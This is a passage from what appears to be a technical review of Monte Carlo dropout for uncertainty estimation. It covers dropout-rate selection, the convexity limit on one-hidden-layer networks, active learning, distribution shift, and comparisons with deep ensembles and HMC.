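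For regression, multiplying the spread by a constant, as Tangsali and colleagues did, may be simpler than changing the dropout rate at prediction time. In a one-layer linear model with rescaled outputs, changing the rate only scales the spread. In a deep network, it also changes the mean prediction, usually for the worse when the rate goes up.

Zeevi and colleagues propose Rate-In, which sets a dropout rate for each layer and each input without using labels. It applies a dropout mask, estimates how much information the layer's output has lost, and lowers the rate if the loss is above a threshold or raises it if below. It repeats this up to 30 times per layer. Accuracy on kidney cells stayed at 68% with a threshold of 0.05 and was 48% with a threshold of 0.20, compared with 9% for a fixed dropout rate of 0.20.

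The comparison sets a threshold of 0.05 against a fixed dropout rate of 0.05, but these don't correspond to the same amount of noise. A smaller fixed rate might have done as well, and Zeevi and colleagues did not tune the fixed rate on labelled data or compare their method with Concrete Dropout. The user still has to choose the threshold, and can't choose it by likelihood without labels. The masks follow a different distribution for each input, so the weights used in the forward passes no longer come from a single distribution, as posterior samples would. Finding the rates takes up to 0.7 seconds per image for classification and up to 90 seconds for a three-dimensional scan.

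### When the data keep arriving

All the methods that use validation data assume a fixed data set to split. A reinforcement learning agent learns from the rewards that follow its own actions, so its data grow as it acts and their distribution shifts as its behaviour improves. A rate that suited the first hundred steps will be too high later, and a validation set from those steps will no longer resemble the data the agent collects.

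Concrete Dropout can keep adjusting the dropout rates as training continues. Gal and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that has to balance a pendulum, where the agent plans with a network that learns how the system moves. Earlier work had used a fixed rate of 0.1, chosen by a grid search over whole runs. With learned rates, the agent matched the earlier reward without the grid search. Both the rates and the spread of the network's predictions on held-out data fell from episode to episode.

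Cini, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning*, used the spread across dropout passes to reduce overestimation in Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each available action, and updates each estimate using the highest estimate for the next situation. The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, so the errors build up. Cini and colleagues replace the maximum with an average that weights each action by the share of dropout passes that rank it first. The dropout rate therefore affects what the agent learns. Suppose two actions have mean estimates of 1.0 and 0.9. If each varies independently across passes with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first action ranks first in 76% of passes and the weighted average is 0.976. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it ranks first in 59% of passes and the weighted average is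 0.959.

They write that the rates should ideally maximise validation likelihood, which is impossible here, and use Concrete Dropout instead. Their agent earned more reward than standard Q-learning on a simulated moon landing and on the Atari game Asterix, and did better on two of three smaller games while matching it on the third. Learned rates alone don't explain this, because ordinary Q-learning with Concrete Dropout did worst of all the versions they compared on Asterix. The weighted average must have made the difference, but they did not test it with a fixed rate. They also had to tune the strength of the entropy term, using a random search for the three smaller games, so a search over the regulariser replaced some of the search that Concrete Dropout was meant to remove.

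## Where the uncertainty estimates fail

The dropout rate mostly sets how large the uncertainty is overall, and has much less effect on where it is largest. For networks with one hidden layer, the theorem by Foong and colleagues implies that no dropout rate can make MC dropout more uncertain between two groups of data points than at both groups.

### The proof for one hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs. Its output is b + Σ_k w_k ψ(a_k(x)), where ψ(a) = max(0, a), a_k(x) is the signal entering hidden unit k, w_k is the weight from that unit to the output, and b is a constant. The first layer has no masks, so a_k(x) is the same in every pass. Each w_k equals M_k with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise, independently of the others. The variance across masks is therefore

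p(1 − p) Σ_k M_k² ψ(a_k(x))².

Along a straight line through the input space, the signal a_k(x) changes at a constant rate, so its square after the ReLU is zero up to some point and a rising parabola beyond it. That curve is convex. The variance is a sum of such curves with positive coefficients, so it is convex too, and between two points it never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. If the variance is 0.01 at two clusters of data, it is at most 0.01 everywhere on the line between them.

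The variance from dropout can be much lower between clusters of data than at them. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, ψ(x) and ψ(−x), where ψ is the ReLU function. Each unit has an output weight of 1, and the dropout rate p is 0.1. The variance of the output is then 0.09x². If the data are clustered at −1 and 1, the variance is 0.09 at the clusters and zero halfway between them, where there are no data.

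Changing p multiplies the whole sum by a constant. Retraining at a new rate also changes the weights, but the formula is convex for any weights, so a better optimiser or prior doesn't help. To check this, Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units to match a chosen variance curve that peaked in a gap. The dropout networks produced an almost constant variance, too low in the gap and too high outside it.

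The theorem would not count against MC dropout if exact inference had the same limitation, as it does in Bayesian linear regression. To check this, Foong and colleagues placed two clusters of points in a two-dimensional input space and compared MC dropout with two references for the exact posterior: a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and the Gaussian process that the network becomes when its hidden layer is infinitely wide. The two references were almost indistinguishable, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them, whereas MC dropout was equally certain in both places.

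Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty estimates differ from the exact posterior's because of correlations between weights. A cluster of data fixes the sum of the hidden units' contributions there but leaves each contribution uncertain. In the exact posterior, one weight can be higher if another is lower, so the variations cancel at the data but not elsewhere. Dropout samples its masks independently, so its variations cannot cancel in this way.

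If dropout is also applied to the inputs, a weaker result still holds. For any set of points that surround the origin, the variance at the origin can't exceed the largest variance among those points. People usually standardise their inputs, which puts the origin at the centre of the data.

The theorem matters most with few input variables, as in maps, time series or a search over a few settings, because with many inputs few test points lie on a line between training points. The UCI regression benchmark also uses networks with one hidden layer, so good scores on it are little evidence that the uncertainty estimates are reliable in gaps between training points.

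### Deeper networks

In principle, a second hidden layer removes this limit. Foong and colleagues proved that for any dropout rate between 0 and 1 and any continuous mean and variance curves on a bounded region, some dropout network with two hidden layers matches both curves as closely as desired. The construction is simpler with Gaussian weights. One unit in the second layer carries the mean. Another carries the square root of the target variance, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds the target variance without changing the mean. This requires the other weights to be almost certain, which dropout can't achieve for a single weight, so the proof for dropout is more complicated.

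The theorem covers the mean and variance at each input separately. It doesn't cover whether the errors at two inputs are correlated, which a joint score tests.

If inputs are dropped too, the variance across dropout passes cannot shrink to zero everywhere unless the average output is the same for all x. A pass that drops every input gives the same output for all x. So if the average outputs at two points differ by Δ, the variances at those points must add up to at least p^D Δ²/2, where p is the dropout rate and D is the number of inputs. With one input, p = 0.1 and Δ = 2, the sum is at least 0.2, so the standard deviation is at least 0.3 at one of the two points, however much data there is. With ten inputs this bound is negligible, but if only one or two of them affect the output, dropping those has a similar effect.

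Training may not find a suitable network even when one exists. On the two-cluster problem, Foong and colleagues compared the standard deviations of the Gaussian process and MC dropout at 300 points along the line between the clusters. In the gap, the Gaussian process's standard deviation was often around ten times that of MC dropout, so the dropout band was much too narrow. At the clusters, it was somewhat smaller than dropout's, so the dropout band was a little too wide. Adding layers didn't help. A higher dropout rate wouldn't either, because it would widen the band at the data as well as in the gap. Results with five input variables were similar.

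A further experiment first fitted the mean and variance to a reference that was uncertain in the gap, then continued with ordinary variational training. The extra uncertainty disappeared. The training objective is therefore at least partly responsible for the missing uncertainty, because the family of distributions contained a better approximation and training moved away from it.

The December 2025 study by Djupskås and colleagues, whose dropout bands did not widen in a gap, is consistent with this, because their networks had two hidden layers. They repeated the test with two input variables and left a hole in the middle of the training data. The Gaussian process became uncertain in the hole. The dropout network had the same variance everywhere and made large errors in the hole, although it was trained on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on only 500.

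Pooling networks trained from different random seeds widened the uncertainty band, and the result came even closer to the Bayesian references when the networks were trained without dropout. In this problem, the useful information about missing data came from varying the seeds, and the dropout masks added little.

The study is small, and its reference models differ from the dropout network in more than the method of inference. The sampled Bayesian network used tanh units, while the dropout network used ReLU. The dropout networks also fitted poorly, with a mean squared error averaging 0.38 over 100 seeds on standardised data, where always predicting the mean would score about 1. Djupskås and colleagues, who kept the dropout rate fixed, write that the method needs further experiments before anyone can reject it fully. Foong and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because their reference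 models share the network's prior.

### Choosing which data to label

Active learning is a practical test of where the uncertainty is. A model picks the unlabelled example it is least certain about, receives the label, retrains and picks again. Foong and colleagues tried this on Naval Propulsion, one of the UCI data sets, with 14 input variables. They started from 5 random examples, added 50 one at a time, and averaged over 20 runs. The table gives the root-mean-square error on test data, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores about 1:

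| Hidden layers | MC dropout, most uncertain | MC dropout, random | Gaussian process, most uncertain | Gaussian process, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

In a network with one hidden layer, selecting points by MC dropout's uncertainty tripled the error compared with selecting them at random. The same strategy cut the error to a third with a Gaussian process. With deeper dropout networks, it did about as well as random selection, and at best 10% better.

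The Gaussian process also did better with random examples, so it is a better model for these data. A fair test of the uncertainty estimates compares the two strategies for the same model. With dropout, choosing examples by uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random, and sometimes worse.

Convexity doesn't fully explain the failure, because MC dropout sometimes did pick examples near the centre of the data. The main problem was that its uncertainty stayed high in clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept sampling from them. This is a real-data example of the objection that the spread does not shrink with more data.

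Foong and colleagues chose the Naval dataset because they had already seen active learning fail on it. Most of its variation lies along a single direction, so many examples lie between others. They note that earlier studies often found that choosing examples with approximate Bayesian networks worked better than choosing them at random. The result shows how badly the method can fail, but not how often.

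### Corrupted images and other shifted data

Large networks usually face new inputs that resemble the training data but have changed in some way, which is a milder problem than an empty gap. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared methods under such shifts. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at five strengths. For Criteo, a dataset of 37 million online advertisements used to predict clicks, they replaced a share of the categorical inputs with random values.

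On CIFAR-10 and Criteo they tuned the dropout rate and other settings by validation log-likelihood, on data without any shift, so the study also tests how well a rate chosen that way holds up. The image networks had dropout before every layer except on the raw inputs, and used 128 passes. The ensemble had ten members. Each cell gives the median negative log-likelihood over all shifted versions, followed by the median calibration error:

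| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120, 0.127 | 2.912, 0.102 | 0.788, 0.097 |
| Single network, temperature scaled | 0.871, 0.049 | 2.837, 0.072 | 0.829, 0.113 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 1.086, 0.136 | 2.858, 0.071 | 0.600, 0.100 |
| MC dropout | 0.771, 0.034 | 3.046, 0.043 | 0.577, 0.085 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.653, 0.037 | 2.446, 0.032 | 0.552, 0.100 |

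On CIFAR-10 and Criteo, MC dropout was much better than a single network and came second to the ensemble. When more than 60% of the Criteo inputs were random, it had a better Brier score than the ensemble. Using dropout only before the last layer, which takes less compute, was hardly better than a single network on the images.

On ImageNet, MC dropout had a worse NLL than the single network, although its probabilities were better calibrated. Masking probably made the predictions less accurate. A lower dropout rate might have done better, since Ovadia and colleagues did not use their automatic search on ImageNet, and Osawa and colleagues found that only very low rates worked on that dataset.

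Temperature scaling with a single temperature fitted on familiar data gives good probabilities on similar data, but its advantage shrinks as the data shift further, and on Criteo it made the NLL worse than no scaling. Comparing dropout rates after temperature scaling is still sensible for familiar data, but it can hide a benefit that MC dropout has on shifted data.

Two further tests used inputs from classes the network had never seen. In a text classifier with a dropout rate of 0.1, only the ensemble consistently gave higher entropy to news posts on new topics. On bacterial DNA sequences, with a dropout rate of 0.2, MC dropout beat temperature scaling and the ensemble beat both. But when the test data included unknown bacteria, fewer than 65% of the best method's predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

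Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 part with an 18-layer network, averaging over five seeds. They tested ordinary images, images with the strongest corruption, and photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. For the house numbers, they report the chance that a random one gets a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 image.

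| | Single network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, ordinary images | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.152 |
| NLL, corrupted images | 2.545 | 2.054 | 1.682 |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Calibration error, corrupted images | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| Separating house numbers | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 |

On corrupted images, MC dropout achieved a little over half of the ensemble's improvement in NLL. Their accuracy was equal, so the remaining difference lies in the probabilities. MC dropout didn't help distinguish the unfamiliar house numbers from ordinary images. The disagreement among its passes rose by a factor of 5.5 from ordinary images to house numbers, but the disagreement among ensemble members was already higher on ordinary images and rose by a factor of 7.5.

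No method was reliable under strong corruption. Even the ensemble had a calibration error of 0.206, so its average confidence may have been as high as 78% when its accuracy was 57.5%.

A network's architecture can affect its uncertainty estimates more than the sampling method does. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compared MC dropout with a version that skips whole blocks of layers at random, using three object detectors trained on everyday photographs. The two methods behaved almost identically under distribution shift, but results varied between detectors. On pictures of tattoos, Faster R-CNN's detection score fell by 76% and its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.796 to 1.569. RT-DETR's score fell by 69%, but its entropy hardly changed, so a user would get almost no warning from either sampling method.

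### Masks, ensembles and the exact posterior

*Deep Ensembles* (2019) gives the usual explanation for why the ensemble does better. Networks trained from different random starts learn quite different functions that all fit the data. Applying different dropout masks to one trained network can produce very different weights, but the resulting functions remain similar. The members of an ensemble therefore disagree more on new inputs than the masked networks do. This explanation is consistent with dropout placing its point masses around a single solution.

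Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better simply because they have more parameters. Doubling the number of filters in the single and dropout networks gave no improvement under moderate or strong shift. Most of the ensemble's gain came from its first five members.

Ensembles' lead over MC dropout is smaller than some tables suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work showing that it narrows once each member is calibrated, and other work showing that much of it can be achieved with less computation. An ensemble of five also needs five training runs, compared with one for MC dropout.

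A good NLL doesn't guarantee that an approximation is close to the exact posterior, and that closeness is hard to measure on a large network. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a 20-layer image classifier, using as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They then compared its predictions with those of methods that need less computation. They measured distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, averaged over images, so it is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for completely different ones.

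| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Distance from HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Independent Gaussian for each weight | 86.5% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

The distance for HMC is measured between one run and the other two, so it shows how much of the remaining gap is sampling noise. The ensemble, which many people regard as non-Bayesian, was closer to the posterior than a standard variational method was. HMC, the best approximation of the posterior, was the least accurate on corrupted images, and a single network beat it at high corruption. HMC was better than the ensemble at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar (0.881 against 0.853).

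Izmailov and colleagues did not test MC dropout, so its distance from the posterior on a network of this size is still unknown. Their results suggest that exact inference may score even lower than MC dropout on the corrupted images in the shift benchmarks, so MC dropout's lower score there isn't evidence that it approximates the posterior poorly. The gap experiments are better evidence of how well it does so, because their references showed what the posterior looks like.

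### Language models

Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers and small regression networks. There is less evidence for language models, and much of it concerns whether the passes vary at all. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) describes a method for training a small language model on a larger one's outputs that compares the two models' uncertainty. As a check, it applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 to two older models, GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B, and ran three passes on each of 500 texts. The mutual information was above zero for every text, averaging 0.049 for GPT2-XL and 0.152 for OPT-2.7B. The probability of the most likely next token changed by about 0.07 to 0.08 between passes.

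Those numbers rule out a constant signal, which was the concern because many language models train with little or no dropout. They don't show that the signal is higher when the model is wrong, since almost any random disturbance would give a mutual information above zero. The method needs only a rough comparison between two models, and its results were no better with seven passes than with three.

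Ma and colleagues, who chose a dropout rate for each model and problem set, tested whether the uncertainty score matches how often answers are right. MC dropout improved calibration, but the predictive entropy levelled off only after about five passes, so a reliable score takes about five times as much computation as one pass. They recommend MC dropout only where the better calibration justifies both the extra computation and the search for a rate.

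Where dropout is applied may also matter. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) applies dropout separately to the attention and feed-forward parts of 19 transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to the paper, most earlier studies covered few models and did not isolate the effect of placement. So a rate that works in one language model is a weak guide to another, even one of similar size.

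### Errors that every pass repeats

MC dropout measures disagreement between passes, so it can't flag an error that every pass makes in the same way. Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, found many such errors in a classifier that detects coughs. They took a network trained by another group, left its weights unchanged, and ran 20 dropout passes on 12,161 recordings that volunteers had made on their own devices.

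Average predictive entropy was higher for correct predictions (0.571) than for wrong ones (0.451). Keeping only the half of the recordings with the lowest entropy should have raised accuracy, but it lowered it from 78.2% to 60.4%. On a cleaner set of environmental sounds, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 95.3%.

Other numbers in the paper make it hard to take this as a general result. The single-pass network had an accuracy of 78.2% and an average confidence about 16.5 points higher, or 94.7%. Solkhan and colleagues write that the average over passes closely followed the single pass, but in a two-class problem, an average confidence of 94.7% allows an average entropy of at most 0.21, less than half the reported values.

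The temperature scaling result also conflicts with the dropout result. After temperature scaling, keeping the most confident half raised accuracy by more than 11 points. Temperature scaling doesn't change which half of a two-class model's predictions are most confident. If the dropout average followed the single pass, both methods would therefore have kept nearly the same recordings, and the accuracies could not have been 60% and at least 89%. The entropies were probably computed from different probabilities than the text describes, or contain a fault, so the reversed ranking is weak evidence against MC dropout.

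The finding about disagreement between masks is more plausible. The mutual information was close to zero for correct and wrong predictions alike, so the output hardly changed from one mask to another. Of 186 sampled false alarms checked by ear, 61% were speech, mainly people saying letters or counting. A network that has learned to treat short bursts of speech as coughs will do so under nearly every mask.

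Solkhan and colleagues caught many of these errors with a different measure. They computed how far each recording's final-layer features lay from those of correctly detected coughs, allowing for the natural spread of those features. A randomly chosen false alarm lay farther away than a randomly chosen real cough with probability 0.86. A cut-off that kept 90% of the real coughs removed about 65% of the false alarms.

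They chose that cut-off using the test labels. When they chose one on validation data instead, it detected 71% of the coughs there but only 21% in the test set. They had defined "normal" coughs from the same validation recordings, which made those recordings look closer to normal than new ones did. Feature distance needs its own held-out data, as the dropout rate does.

### Where MC dropout does better

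The evidence for MC dropout comes mainly from studies that score whole predictions. Averaging over masks flattens the predicted probabilities, which improves these scores on corrupted images even if the extra uncertainty is not especially well placed. The gap and active-learning experiments instead test whether the uncertainty is large in the right places. MC dropout often does well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

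Studies also disagree about whether Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty estimates are too large or too small, partly because the spread of its predictions responds so little to the data. The same dropout rate can be too high where the data determine the function closely and too low where they don't.

Grogan, Dutta and colleagues (2024) give an example of the first case in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*. They trained a network with 963 parameters on 80,000 noise-free points from a formula for turbulent flow, so very little should have remained uncertain. Even at a dropout rate of 0.1%, the spread was much larger than the network's errors. Dropout also made the predictions less accurate, with an error of 0.00124, compared with 0.00068 for a single network without dropout and 0.00043 for an ensemble of 40.

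The spread was probably a noisy estimate as well. With two inputs and 40 hidden units at a dropout rate of 0.1%, about 96% of passes drop no units, so the whole spread would have come from only about six of the 150 passes.

The ensemble, by contrast, underestimated its uncertainty. In one region its error was 0.018, three times its spread of 0.006, because its members had all learned much the same wrong function there.

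In *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories*, a single model using MC dropout at a rate of 0.1% gave a larger spread than an ensemble where the ensemble's spread was small, and a smaller spread in the region where the ensemble was least certain. This would be expected if dropout's spread varies too little across inputs, although the ensemble isn't a true reference either.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* reports the clearest win for MC dropout over an ensemble. With learned dropout rates, the MC dropout intervals contained all of the true values, while the intervals of a ten-member ensemble contained less than half the share of true values they should have. MC dropout also needed only one training run. The test covered one car part with two design variables. On a problem this simple, separately trained networks are likely to learn similar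 functions and make similar errors. The paper suggests that more varied shapes would make the ensemble members disagree more.

Intervals can also contain every true value because they are too wide, and the study describes its intervals as conservative. Tangsali and colleagues' learned dropout rates, by contrast, gave intervals that were far too narrow on car aerodynamics.

The methods' rankings change between data sets even within one study. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tested classifiers on tabular data, with test examples from the tails of the input distribution. On the Adult data set, MC dropout ranked behind both a deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble, a low-compute ensemble whose members share most of their weights. MC dropout gave the highest epistemic uncertainty of the three methods on Phoneme and the lowest on Breast Cancer. Zamyatin and colleagues,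 by contrast, found that BatchEnsemble on images behaved almost like a single network.
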